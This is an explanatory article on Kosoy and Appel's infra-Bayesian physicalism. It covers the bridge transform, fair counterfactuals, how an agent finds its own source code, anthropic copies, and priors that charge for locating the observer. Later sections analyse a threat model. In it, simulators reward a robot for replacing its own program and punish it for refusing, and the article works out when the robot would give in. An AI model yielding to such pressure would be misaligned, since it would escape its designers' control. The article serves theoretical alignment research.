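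Proposition 2.5 shows why the total variation distance is a sensible measure here. The lamp behaves exactly as if someone tossed a fair coin before setting it. On heads, the lamp shows the program's output. On tails, it is off with probability 0.6, whatever the output. The lamp is therefore off with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if the output is 1. Any mechanism of this kind must use the program's output at least half the time to produce these probabilities, so the chance that the universe runs the program is at least 0.5.

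The probability that the computation runs could also be as high as 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to a toy quantum agent, notes that the greatest probability of a computation running is always 1, so it studies the greatest probability of the computation not running. For the noisy lamp, these two maximums are 1 and 0.5. They add up to more than 1 because each is taken over a set, and different members of the set reach them.

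As the two columns of chances approach each other, the limit of 0.5 rises smoothly towards 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform is continuous when all the sets are finite, but it can jump when there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose a lamp can have any brightness between 0 and 1, and a program's output changes that brightness slightly. However small the change is, the exact brightness reveals the output, so the universe certainly runs the program. If the output doesn't change the brightness at all, the universe may not run the program. A weaker kind of continuity still seems to hold in the infinite case.

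### Why the transform cannot rule a computation out

Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for the definition comes from its mathematical properties; the idea that unfixed outputs can vary freely was not their original motive. The case for the definition therefore depends largely on whether an account of running a program ought to have those properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that using every map from Γ to Γ "doesn't feel fully principled". The members of Γ are lists of program outputs, and an arbitrary map can rearrange these lists in ways that have nothing to do with individual programs. The quantum results mostly require only that some map takes any given computational universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

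Downward closure, Proposition 2.4, is the most consequential of them. If a contribution belongs to Br(Θ), it still belongs after the agent moves some of its weight to triples with a smaller α, as long as α still contains y. This holds because a smaller α causes more deletions, so the steps in the definition leave less weight than before, and the result is still in Θ because Θ contains everything smaller than its members. In case B, downward closure is how the transform gets from (0, {0, 1}, off) to (0, {0}, off).

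Kosoy and Appel state the property in terms of expectations. One contribution is below another if every function that never decreases as α grows has an expectation at most as high under the first as under the second. They prove that this is equivalent to being able to turn the higher contribution into the lower one by moving weight to smaller sets and possibly discarding some. The proof, which the appendix credits to Kosoy, treats the movement of weight as flow through a directed network and uses a standard theorem about the largest flow a network can carry.

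Because of downward closure, the transform can show with certainty that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs. Suppose a version of the transform without downward closure ruled out that the unplugged lamp's universe runs the program. If someone then opened the base of the lamp and found a chip with the digit stored in its memory, the agent would have to withdraw a conclusion it had been certain of, although nothing it believed about the lamp was wrong. With downward closure, the agent would move from "perhaps" to "yes", which only narrows the possibilities.

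This seems a good reason to be cautious about the parts of the universe that a hypothesis leaves out. It is less persuasive if Φ is meant to be a complete description, because Φ would then already include any such chip. Downward closure also restricts what the agent can value, and a conservative variant from 2025 omits downward closure.

### Learning more about outputs or about physics

An agent can refine a hypothesis by narrowing its beliefs without changing Φ. According to Proposition 2.9, if Θ₁ is contained in Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is contained in Br(Θ₂). This follows from the definition, since a contribution that always ends up inside the smaller set also ends up inside the larger one. For example, when the agent moves from case B to case C, it rules out (1, off), and the transform no longer includes the possibility that the universe does not run the program.

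A small repair therefore could not remove the oddity in case C. If a transform gives "perhaps" in case B and respects Proposition 2.9, it can only narrow that verdict when the agent learns the digit, so in case C it must either keep both possibilities open or settle on one. Keeping both open would allow a known output to vary without contradicting the agent's beliefs, which the definition's test is meant to exclude.

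The agent can also refine a hypothesis by describing the physical world in more detail. Let Φ₁ contain the two states of the unplugged lamp, and let Φ₂ describe both the lamp and the chip in its base. A function t from Φ₂ to Φ₁ forgets the chip. If the agent applies the bridge transform to the detailed hypothesis and then forgets the chip, it concludes that the universe runs the program. If it forgets the chip first and then applies the transform, the program may or may not run, as in case B. By Proposition 2.10, the first result is always contained in the second, because forgetting details can merge physical states that recorded different outputs but can't make outputs easier to tell apart.

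*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* relies on this property. Its physical states are the outcomes of measurements on the agent and its environment together, and its programs give the agent's action after each history of observations. The paper first uses only a final reading of the agent's memory to find an upper limit on the probability that the universe does not run the agent on a given history. Adding further measurements can lower this limit but never raise it. In an example with a single qubit, the simplest quantum system, one extra measurement brings the limit below the standard quantum probability that the agent does not make the observation. An agent that considered only the memory reading would have no false beliefs, but it would underestimate how much the universe must compute.

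Some additional details make no difference. Suppose Φ₂ includes a thermometer that reads warm if the lamp is on and cold if it is off. An agent that knows the lamp's state can work out the thermometer reading without knowing anything more about the program. By Proposition 2.11, both descriptions give the same beliefs about y and α whenever the detailed state depends on program outputs only through the coarse state, even if the extra detail is random or subject to Knightian uncertainty. Adding such details therefore can't make a universe appear to run more programs.

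### Applying the transform twice

If α captures everything that physics fixes about the programs, it should be able to replace the physical state. Proposition 2.8 confirms this. If we apply the bridge transform, discard the original state x, and apply the transform again with α as the new physical state, we get a second set of manifest facts. This second set can always be the same as the first, and downward closure also allows it to be smaller, but it can never be larger. This property is called idempotence.

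For the unplugged lamp, the first application gives three possible sets, {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. In the second application, these sets serve as physical states. If the state is {0}, only output 0 can accompany it, so the second set must also be {0}. If the state is {0, 1}, either output can accompany it, so the second set can be {0, 1} as well.

In the general proof, the rule about compatible states in Proposition 2.7 ensures that the second set contains nothing outside the first. To show that the two sets can be equal, the appendix proves that changing outputs with a map s and making the usual deletions turns any member of Br(Θ) into another member. This works because changing outputs with two maps in turn is the same as changing them with a single combined map, which the definition already covers.

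If the transform were not idempotent, its result would depend on how many times the agent applied it, and there would be no reason to prefer any particular number.

### Mixing hypotheses

An agent usually has more than one hypothesis. Suppose it thinks a lamp is equally likely to be wired normally, so that it is on when the program prints 1, or in reverse, so that it is on when the program prints 0. Under either hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output, and the universe certainly runs the program.

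Suppose the agent instead averages the two hypotheses before applying the transform, with a state space that contains only on and off. If the output is 0, the lamp is off under normal wiring and on under reversed wiring, so each state has probability 0.5. Each state also has probability 0.5 if the output is 1, so the lamp no longer carries any information about the output. The contribution with weight 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, off) and 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, on) now passes the test, which raises the greatest probability that the universe does not run the program from 0 to 1. If the agent were 90 percent sure of normal wiring, this maximum would be 0.2.

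Proposition 2.12 states that the mixture of two transforms is always contained in the transform of the mixture, so mixing can lose information in this way but cannot create it. For the lamp with unknown wiring, the mixture of the transforms contains only the possibility that the universe runs the program, while the transform of the mixture also contains the possibility that it doesn't.

The loss occurs because the averaged description does not record which hypothesis a state came from. If the physical states include the wiring, as in "off with normal wiring" and "off with reversed wiring", the output can be read from the state again. By Proposition 2.13, when two hypotheses have no physical states in common, mixing them before the transform gives the same result as mixing after it. The proof splits each contribution from the mixed transform into two parts, one on each hypothesis's states.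 Each part, scaled up to account for the weight of its hypothesis, passes that hypothesis's test on its own.

For this reason Kosoy and Appel transform each hypothesis before they mix. If ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis Θᵢ, Definition 1.2 gives the combined beliefs about computations as

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) pr_{el Γ} Br(Θᵢ).

The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis, forgets the physical states, and then takes the weighted average. It cannot average the hypotheses with their physical states included, because a hypothesis about particles and a hypothesis about fields have different state spaces. Once it forgets those states, it can average the remaining beliefs about y and α, because they are all defined on the same space, el Γ. For example, if the agent gives weight 0.6 to the lamp that shows the output and 0.4 to the unplugged lamp, the greatest probability that the universe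 does not run the program is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

The rule treats doubt between hypotheses differently from chance within one. An agent with two equally weighted hypotheses about whether the wiring reverses the program's output concludes that the universe runs the program. An agent with a single hypothesis, in which the lamp is on or off with equal chances whatever the output, concludes that the universe may not run it. Both agents would make the same predictions about the lamp. The difference is reasonable if the wiring is a physical fact that someone could check, because a description that includes the wiring contains the output, and one that omits it just leaves out detail. If nothing in the world records whether the lamp reversed the output, no one could recover the output by examining the lamp, and the second agent's conclusion is the better one.

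## How does the agent find itself and choose what to do?

The list of programs in a physicalist hypothesis includes the agent's own source code, G, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The agent uses G instead of a location to find itself. If a universe runs G on some history, the agent exists in that universe with that history as its past. The agent must know the text of G, and the prior may not count that information.

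Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent about to enter a room that may be red. To check whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent applies the bridge transform's test to G with a red room as its input. If raising the left hand and raising the right hand would correspond to different physical universes, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see red. The agent can obtain the text of G by quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own code.

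Each program on the list prints a single symbol, so an agent with many possible actions needs several programs for each history. For example, two programs that print one bit each are enough for four actions. In Definition 1.3, G_y(h) is the action that G takes on history h according to the computational universe y, found by looking up the outputs of those programs in y and decoding them.

### Which histories are real

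Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1, sees red (r) or green (g), and chooses 0 or 1 again. G then has five possible inputs, which are the empty history, 0r, 0g, 1r and 1g. If the list contains no other computations, Γ has 2^5 = 32 members, and each is a complete policy. If physics fixes only G(empty) = 0 and G(0r) = 1, the set α contains the eight policies that agree with both facts.

Kosoy and Appel call a complete sequence of actions and observations, such as 0r1, a "destiny". Under their Definition 1.5, a history h is real for a given y and α if it meets two conditions.

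1. Physics fixes every earlier action in h. If h contains the action a after a shorter history k, then G_y′(k) = a for every y′ in α.
2. Some destiny that begins with h is consistent with y.

The second condition is a check on the agent's computer, and it holds automatically here because this agent doesn't have one. The empty history is real because it contains no earlier actions. The histories 0r and 0g are real, and 1r and 1g are not, because physics fixes the first action as 0. A history can be real even if the universe does not run G on it, as with 0g, because the first condition covers only earlier actions.

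An experienced history is a real history followed by an action that physics also fixes. In the example, the experienced histories are "0" and "0r1". None begins with "0g", because the policies in α give different actions after green is observed.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent must suppose that G behaves as π prescribes. The naive way to do this (Definition 1.4) is to keep only the pairs (y, α) in which G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h. The fair counterfactual requires this equality only for real histories.

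| History | Real? | Does physics fix G's next action? | Fair counterfactual | Naive counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | Yes | Yes, as 0 | Must match π | Must match π |
| 0r | Yes | Yes, as 1 | Must match π | Must match π |
| 0g | Yes | No | Must match π | Must match π |
| 1r | No | No | Free | Must match π |
| 1g | No | No | Free | Must match π |

If π begins with 0 and responds to red with 1, the naive counterfactual allows only one of the eight members of α, π itself, to be the true computational universe. The fair counterfactual allows four, because G may do anything on 1r and 1g. A policy that begins with 1 or responds to red with 0 contradicts what physics fixes, so both counterfactuals remove all the weight on this α.

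### Copies with false memories

Kosoy and Appel reject the naive counterfactual, which updateless decision theory suggests, because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that start with false memories.

Suppose a robot tests a footbridge for ten days and finds it safe every time. Under one hypothesis, the tests really happened. Under another, someone writes ten days of good results into a memory file, runs G on that file once, and destroys something valuable if the output is "cross". With the naive counterfactual, the robot's choice after ten good tests affects its expected loss under both hypotheses. An eleventh test would not help, because someone could just as easily have written eleven good results. The robot can never rely on its memory, so it can never learn from experience.

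With the fair counterfactual, the history in the file is not real, because that universe never ran G on the earlier days. The robot's policy therefore doesn't constrain what G does with the file, and the worst case is the same whichever policy the robot considers, so the hypothesis has no effect on the decision. Kosoy told Filan that the agent treats such a copy as something external that it doesn't control.

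This makes learning possible, but it can leave real damage out of the comparison between policies. If someone does run G on the file, a robot whose policy is to cross after ten good tests causes damage that the fair counterfactual does not count. Kosoy and Appel accept this because they want to prove that their agents learn, and they see no way to prove it for an agent that doubts its own memory.

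The first condition concerns the continuity of the agent's history. A robot that shuts down overnight and resumes with the same record still has a continuous history, even though the machine stopped. A simulated robot also has one if the people running the simulation invent the test results but run G on all ten days. The fair counterfactual therefore protects the agent from false memories but not from false surroundings.

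The second condition lets the agent trust its computer in the same way. Suppose the robot asks its computer for a digit of pi and the screen shows 1. In a computational universe where the digit is 0, no destiny containing that screen is consistent with y, so that history is not real and the robot is not responsible for what it does next. The robot can therefore plan its response as if the digit were 1.

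Kosoy and Appel call Definition 1.5 tentative because they have only one result in its favor. They show that the fair counterfactual depends only on what a policy does on inputs it could actually reach. In the example, two policies that both begin with 0 and differ only on 1r and 1g have the same counterfactual. A better justification would be a theorem showing that agents who use the definition learn well. Kosoy told Filan that they had not proved any such theorem, but she expected simple learning bounds to hold. For example, if the agent can run an experiment with almost no loss and the result reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

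### The loss of a policy

The agent can now evaluate a policy. If ζ gives the prior weights of the hypotheses and L is the loss function, the policy loss is

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_C)(L), where C is the set of pairs (y, α) that the fair counterfactual for π allows.

Here Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) denotes the agent's combined beliefs about computations, from Definition 1.2, and ⊤_C is the set of all contributions that put weight only on C. The agent keeps the contributions in its combined beliefs that are compatible with π and takes the highest expected loss among them. The best policy is the one that makes this highest expected loss as low as possible.

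The calculation gives sensible answers only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. Suppose G runs once, with a loss of 0.3 if it prints 0 and 0.9 if it prints 1. An agent with no view about its output computes policy losses equal to these and chooses 0. Now suppose the agent has a single probability distribution and is 99 percent sure that it will print 0. The policy loss is then 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 for printing 0 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for printing 1, because the probability assigned to the other output counts as zero loss. This agent would print 1, the worse action, because it considered that action unlikely.

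The agent chooses a whole policy in advance and never discards a hypothesis, but its actions still depend on what it observes. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and after action 0 the light turns red in one and green in the other. The policy's response to red changes the loss only in the universe where G runs on 0r (action 0, then red). The agent therefore picks the response that is best in that universe, just as a Bayesian would after seeing red and discarding the other hypothesis.

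### Universes with no copies, one copy or many

A policy's overall loss is the weighted average of its losses under the separate hypotheses. Adding the same amount to every policy's loss does not change which policy is best, so a hypothesis affects the choice only if policies differ in their loss under it.

Suppose a selfish robot must go left or right to find a charger, and considers four hypotheses.

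| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Loss if it goes left | Loss if it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot exists | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| The universe runs the robot on every possible history | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| One robot, charger on the left | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One robot, charger on the right | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.840 | 0.844 |

The robot goes left. In the universe without a robot, the loss is 1 under every policy. In the universe that runs the robot on every history, the loss is 0 under every policy, because some copy always finds a charger and Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss takes its value from the best-off copy. These two hypotheses have 90 percent of the weight but don't affect the choice, so it depends only on the other two.

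A Bayesian could instead condition on its own existence, deleting the first hypothesis and dividing the remaining weights by 0.2. The expected losses are then 0.20 for left and 0.22 for right, so the choice is the same. The two methods also agree when a hypothesis gives the agent only some probability of existing. Suppose two universes have equal prior weight, and the robot exists with probability 0.9 in one, because that universe has factories, and with probability one in a million in the other. The robot's policy matters only if the robot exists, so for the same gain from a good policy, the universe with factories has 900,000 times as much influence on the choice of policy. Locating-cost priors did not directly favor a theory in this way for explaining the agent's origin.

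The methods can disagree about identical copies. If the universe with the charger on the right contained ten identical robots, an agent that weighted universes by their number of copies would multiply 0.04 by ten and go right. A physicalist agent would still go left, because the manifest facts are a set of fixed outputs, and running G on the same history ten times fixes the same output as running it once. Two robots that see different things count separately because they run G on different histories.

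Kosoy defended this to Filan by arguing that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, and they still seem to be two if they stand side by side. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or might just have thicker wires, and it isn't clear how many copies that makes. The argument shows that the count has no sharp boundary, but not that it is meaningless in clear cases, such as ten separate robots in ten identical rooms. Someone who thinks numbers matter could accept that the count is vague in borderline cases.

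*Anthropics without Reference Classes*, a page on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses a related disagreement among philosophers. Nick Bostrom proposed that people should reason as if they were random members of some class of observers, but the choice of class is arbitrary. Radford Neal instead proposed that people condition on the fact that someone with exactly their memories exists. His method also depends on whether such a person exists, not on how many there are. According to the page, it works well in small finite cases but runs into trouble in a sufficiently large multiverse, because no observation can count against a theory in which people with every possible set of memories exist.

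For a physicalist agent, such universes instead drop out of the decision. The agent can also handle Hutter's theories that contain everything without needing an address for the observer. His program that prints the counting numbers produces the same output whatever G does, so by the bridge transform's test it need not run G, and G has no influence there. The program that runs all programs does run G, on every input, but G has little influence there because almost everything happens whatever the agent chooses.

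But the agent stops acting on the second theory without finding it improbable, and whether it stops depends on its loss function. Kosoy and Appel concede that universes containing every history would still influence the agent's choices if its loss depended only on its actions. For example, if a robot cares only about raising its left hand, its policy makes as much difference in such a universe as in any other. They consider such losses contrived.

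### Measuring an agent's intelligence

An agent's source code G determines its policy, but so far we have treated the policy π as if it could vary while G stayed fixed. Kosoy and Appel therefore also define a score for the code itself. Let G* be the policy that G follows, and draw a random policy from some baseline distribution ξ. In Definition 1.6, the physicalist intelligence of G is minus the logarithm of the probability that the random policy has a policy loss no higher than that of G*. With logarithms to base 2, if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G*, the agent has an intelligence of 10 bits.

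In the two-step example, each of the 32 policies has the same loss as three others that differ from it only on histories it can't reach. If all 32 are equally likely, a random policy has at least a 4 in 32 chance of matching the agent's loss, so no agent in a world this small can score more than 3 bits.

No agent has infinite intelligence on this measure, so there is no obvious physicalist counterpart to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with an unlimited time horizon could have arbitrarily high finite scores. Such an agent would use quining to get its own code, then search by brute force for a policy whose loss is close enough to the minimum.

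### Agreement with Cartesian agents

If an agent is separate from its environment, the new theory should give the same answers as the old one, and Corollary 4.3 shows that it does under two assumptions. First, the environment is causal, meaning that it responds only to the actions the agent has taken so far and not to what the agent would have done in other situations. The environment may still involve Knightian uncertainty, in which case it is a set of ordinary causal environments. Second, the agent's computer never shows a result that contradicts the policy. Together, these assumptions imply that the computer can't simulate the agent on any history except its actual past.

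Kosoy and Appel translate such an environment into a physicalist hypothesis by letting the physical states be destinies. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and the environment gives the probability of each destiny under each policy. Suppose that after action 0 the light turns red with probability 0.7, and the agent is considering a policy that begins with 0, then responds to red with 1 and to green with 0. If the destiny 0r1 has a loss of 0.1 and 0g0 has a loss of 0.5, the ordinary expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. According to the corollary, the policy loss is also 0.22.

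Kosoy (2021) proves this in an appendix to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The main step shows that the experienced histories are exactly the beginnings of the actual destiny. If the destiny is 0r1, α contains the same eight policies as before, which are all the policies compatible with that destiny. A history such as 0g1 first departs from the destiny at an observation. Some policies in α respond to green with 1 and others with 0, so physics does not fix the last action and the agent does not experience this history. A history such as 1r0 first departs at an action, and no policy in α takes that action, so the agent does not experience this history either. The only experienced histories are "0" and "0r1", and the selfish loss then equals the ordinary loss of 0r1.

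Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a computer that can run other programs. The environment may depend on what those programs output, but the agent's beliefs about their outputs must not depend on its policy. The transform may leave open whether the universe runs the other programs. In the proof, Kosoy compares the two extremes, in which the universe runs all of them or none. The loss is the same in both because a selfish loss depends only on the runs of G.

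The two corollaries show that the bridge transform and the fair counterfactual add no errors of their own in familiar settings. They are weaker evidence about whether the theory is right in unfamiliar settings, because Kosoy and Appel chose a selfish loss that matches the Cartesian loss whenever the agent has a single complete life.

### A predictor that runs the agent

The agreement no longer holds when a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that does not arise. Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents were supposed to handle problems with predictors well. In an earlier interview, on AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of these problems, including counterfactual mugging, in a completely formal way. In counterfactual mugging, what happens after one result of a coin toss depends on what the agent would have done after the other.

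Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it offers the robot a prize. On tails, it makes no offer but simulates the robot receiving one, and fines the real robot heavily if the simulated robot accepts.

| Policy | Heads | Tails, actual robot | Tails, simulated robot | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

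A Cartesian agent averages the heads column and the column for the actual robot, and declines. For a selfish physicalist agent, the simulation is another run of G. The universe has also run G on the earlier steps, so the simulated history is continuous and therefore real. On tails, the agent's loss equals that of whichever robot is better off. If its policy is to accept, the simulated robot is better off because it gets the prize. The heavy fine on the actual robot then does not count, so the physicalist agent accepts.

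The belief that a simulated experience is worth as much as any other might justify part of this result, but not the disregard for the robot that pays the fine. Kosoy and Appel treat the disagreement as an artifact and suggest two repairs. One works only if the predictor ends its simulation early, leaving the simulated robot's life incomplete. The selfish loss is then calculated from the worst possible continuation of that life. If that continuation has a loss of 1, the actual robot is never worse off than the simulated one, and the physicalist losses become 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the Cartesian ones.

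The other repair is an unselfish loss function that counts only copies in the "baseline reality". It would have to identify those copies by the computations around them, because a physicalist loss cannot refer to physical states.

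## Are the bits saved, or are they paid somewhere else?

A physicalist agent needs no rule for reading its camera, so its prior can weight a hypothesis by the length of the universe's description alone. In the example with the simulators, our universe took 400 bits to describe, plus 300 for the camera rule, and the simulators' universe took 410, plus 50 for their output channel. Without the 300 and 50 bits for location, the totals are 400 and 410, so our universe has 2^10, or 1,024, times the prior weight of the simulators' universe. With those bits included, the simulators' universe had 2^240 times the weight of ours.

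The reversal depends on the simulators' universe being harder to describe than ours. If it took 390 bits, they would still lead by 1,024.

### Weight and influence

Prior weight alone does not determine the agent's choice, because a hypothesis affects that choice only if policies differ in their loss under it. Suppose a 5-bit hypothesis allows anything to happen. It has 2^395 times the weight of our universe, but its worst-case loss is 1 under every policy, so it does not affect the choice.

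The simulators' universe has an effect because the simulators reward the robot for replacing its program and punish it for refusing. They have run the robot's code from the beginning, so the simulated history counts as real. The table's weights are relative to the simulators' universe, and its losses are invented.

| Hypothesis | Relative weight | Loss if the robot keeps its program | Loss if it replaces its program |
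|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 1,024 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Simulators' universe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 205.8 | 819.2 |

The robot keeps its program. With the locating costs restored, it would replace itself.

A lead of 1,024 gives no protection against small demands. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the simulators' largest threat is worth 1 in the table's units. The robot refuses any demand that would increase its loss in our universe by more than 1/1,024 and gives in to smaller ones. There could also be many universes with simulators, and if 1,024 different universes of 410 bits each led to the same demand, they would together weigh as much as ours. Repeating the simulation within one universe would not help the simulators, since a physicalist agent ignores the number of identical copies.

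### Who pays for the source code?

The physicalist agent uses its own source code, G, which an ordinary prior that charges for locating the observer does not use. Suppose G is 5,000 bits long. If a hypothesis had to include G before the agent could find itself, the hypothesis for our universe would need at least 5,400 bits, compared with 700 using a camera rule. The saving therefore depends on leaving G out of the bit count.

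It makes sense to allow this because the robot has its code before it takes its first picture, and a prior normally penalizes only what the agent doesn't already know. With quining, the engineers don't even have to store a second copy of G in the program.

But a defender of location penalties can also ask not to count the bits that specify G. The location rule can then be "find where G runs and read off the inputs", which needs only as many bits as a general method for finding a given program in a physical universe. Suppose this method takes 80 bits.

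| Prior | Our universe | Simulators' universe | Which leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating cost, G not given | 400 + 300 = 700 | 410 + 50 = 460 | Simulators, by 240 bits |
| Locating cost, G given | 400 + 80 = 480 | 410 + 50 = 460 | Simulators, by 20 bits |
| Physicalist | 400 | 410 | Ours, by 10 bits |

With these numbers, knowing G accounts for 220 of the 300 bits that our universe saves. The simulators stay ahead in the second row because a prior that charges for locating the observer counts the shortest rule for each universe, and the rule for their output channel is shorter than the general method. Beyond knowledge of the code, the bridge transform contributes a single method that the physicalist agent applies to every universe. The method's length therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and the simulators gain nothing from an output channel that is easy to describe.

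Some of the information about location moves into the loss function. Suppose a universe runs G in two robots, one in a red room and one in a green room. A prior that counts the bits needed to locate the observer adds one bit for picking out either robot, and its agent expects to see each color with probability one half. The physicalist prior doesn't add that bit, and its agent doesn't get a prediction about which color it will see. Both histories are real, and the loss function has to determine how much each counts.

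### What the hypothesis must still contain

Both kinds of agent also need bits to describe the state of the universe, meaning where all the matter is. Kosoy and Appel admit that a bridge rule is short compared with a description of that state, though not compared with the laws of physics.

A physicalist hypothesis also has to connect physical states to program outputs. A bare description of physics covers only Φ, while Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. If the hypothesis had to state that G's output moves a particular arm in a particular factory, it would contain a bridge rule again. Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify this connection. She answered that the agent starts with a prior that allows any connection, or none, and narrows it down using evidence. That explains how the agent could learn the connection, but it doesn't show that the correct connection has a short description.

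The description can be kept short by making the laws of physics a program on the list. The hypothesis can then be that the physical state follows that program's output. Whether a different action by G would change that output is a mathematical question, and the hypothesis need not include the robot. Kosoy and Appel use this idea in one of their constructions for loss functions, where the agent influences the world only through the dependence between G and the program for the world's dynamics.

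On this reading, the bits are saved, but locating the observer takes computing time instead, and nobody knows how much. An agent with unlimited computing power could look through the universe and find every run of G. A real robot can't simulate the universe, so it must use partial calculations to form beliefs about whether the universe runs G.

### Each view inside the other's prior

Solomonoff's prior is universal, meaning that if another computable prior takes k bits to describe, Solomonoff's prior gives every prediction at least 2^−k times the weight that the other prior does. Kosoy and Appel consider whether this makes their theory unnecessary. A selfish physicalist agent can be redescribed as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior that favors the observations G would receive in simple universes. AIXI's prior would seem to include this one already, so AIXI could learn to reason like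 a physicalist.

They answer that k is too large, because a description of the peculiar prior has to contain G and, if some universes run several copies of the agent, the loss function too. No computer can run AIXI, so it has no finite source code to use as G.

Any agent that a computer can run has finite code, but a highly intelligent one needs a long program. Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence compares an agent with random policies. Suppose those policies are drawn from a simplicity prior and the agent's program is 20 bits long. The draw then produces the agent's own policy with probability at least 2^−20, so the agent can't score more than 20 bits. An agent that scores 5,000 bits must therefore have a program of roughly 5,000 bits or more. If it is Cartesian, it gives physicalism a prior weight of about 2^−5,000 or less and needs a great deal of data to accept physicalism. The robot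 may never have a reason to accept it, because the 700-bit hypothesis with a camera rule fits the same pictures.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a physicalist agent considers the hypothesis that it stands outside the world, like a person playing a video game. The hypothesis must include a description of G to specify that the player's actions are G's outputs. The agent can use G to look for itself without making a hypothesis longer, but a hypothesis that has to describe a particular program is longer and gets less prior weight. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives dualism a tiny prior weight, and if it were outside its world, it would be slow to find out.

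Universality therefore doesn't make the choice between the two priors harmless. Each agent could in principle learn the other's view, but its handicap is roughly the length of its own code, which grows with its intelligence.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a compromise, in which the prior measures description length relative to G. Mentioning G would then take almost no bits, and for selfish agents the two views would start out roughly equal. The definition is circular, because the prior is part of the agent and so part of G, but they expect quining to resolve this. The compromise seems to have a drawback they don't discuss. If hypotheses can refer to G in almost no bits, they can also use few bits to state exceptions about what G sees, and the towel over the camera becomes a problem again.

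Kosoy and Appel think an intelligent agent's code need not be long when computing time is limited, because a computer might then be unable to find the best policy even if a short program could produce it. They expect a similar penalty to come from the size of the state space required for the translation into Cartesian terms.

Some Cartesian agents might also discover physicalism by themselves. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer may be able to run a short version of its own program on it, and can then define physicalist hypotheses by referring to that version. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer that can solve the halting problem, on which AIXI is a short program. She thought starting out as a physicalist would still have advantages. Even if it had none, researchers would need the theory to understand which hypothesis such an agent ends up believing.

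### Agents that do not know their own code

A person cannot print out the program that her brain runs. Kosoy argues that this is not really a problem. If the theory is meant as advice, she should follow a certain procedure, which can obtain its own code by quining even though she can't obtain hers. In effect, she runs a physicalist agent that has her prior and values inside herself. If the theory is meant as a description, only the observer who measures an agent's intelligence needs to know the agent's code.

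The first answer changes what the agent locates. Suppose the person carries out the procedure with a notebook. The procedure searches the universe for places where someone is carrying it out on those notes, and it can predict the next note. Her eyes and hand link the notes to what she saw, so she hasn't had to describe that link. But the procedure has not located her unless its hypotheses also include something about the person holding the pencil.

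Self-reference can also have more than one solution, so the theory may give several recommendations for the same problem. Kosoy thinks this could be useful. In some decision puzzles, one self-referring version of an agent does worse than an agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions, but another version might do as well as the causal agent.

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about source code as a task for later work. Including it would add a variable to every hypothesis, and they would have to decide how the bridge transform should treat that variable. Kosoy later added that quining might make this unnecessary. The uncertainty matters if, for example, engineers change the robot's program overnight, because the new program did not choose yesterday's actions. Unless the robot knows that the old and new programs would have acted alike, it has no reason, under the definition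 of a real history, to trust yesterday's records.

The bits needed to locate an observer return explicitly when an agent has to see the world from someone else's point of view. Kosoy has proposed a variant for an AI whose human user may be a Cartesian agent. Each hypothesis must then include a bridge rule that maps physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the prior penalizes the bits needed to specify that rule. The AI could come to believe in a simulation that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy does not consider this an alignment failure, because the user would find the same simulation just as convincing.

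### What becomes of the four complaints

The complaint about origins has the clearest remedy, since the policy loss already gives more influence to universes that are likely to run G.

Physicalism handles the case of the towel over the camera nearly as well. A physicalist hypothesis needs about 300 bits to specify the camera before it can state the 12-bit exception for black pixels, so the robot gives the exception a relative weight of 2^−312 instead of 1/4,096. Kosoy and Appel put the penalty at about the length of the agent's source code. Either way, the solution works only if the prior doesn't treat G as already known.

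Manipulation by simulators is less of a danger but still possible, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. They hope "consensus" algorithms will handle the remaining risk. An agent using such an algorithm acts when its leading hypotheses agree and otherwise does something cautious, such as asking a person. This works only if the agent consults the true hypothesis. Under the prior that penalizes locating the observer, the robot would have to consult hypotheses 2^240 times less likely than its favorite, and they would hardly ever agree. With only 10 bits between our universe and the simulators', it could ignore any hypothesis more than 2^10 times less likely than its favorite.

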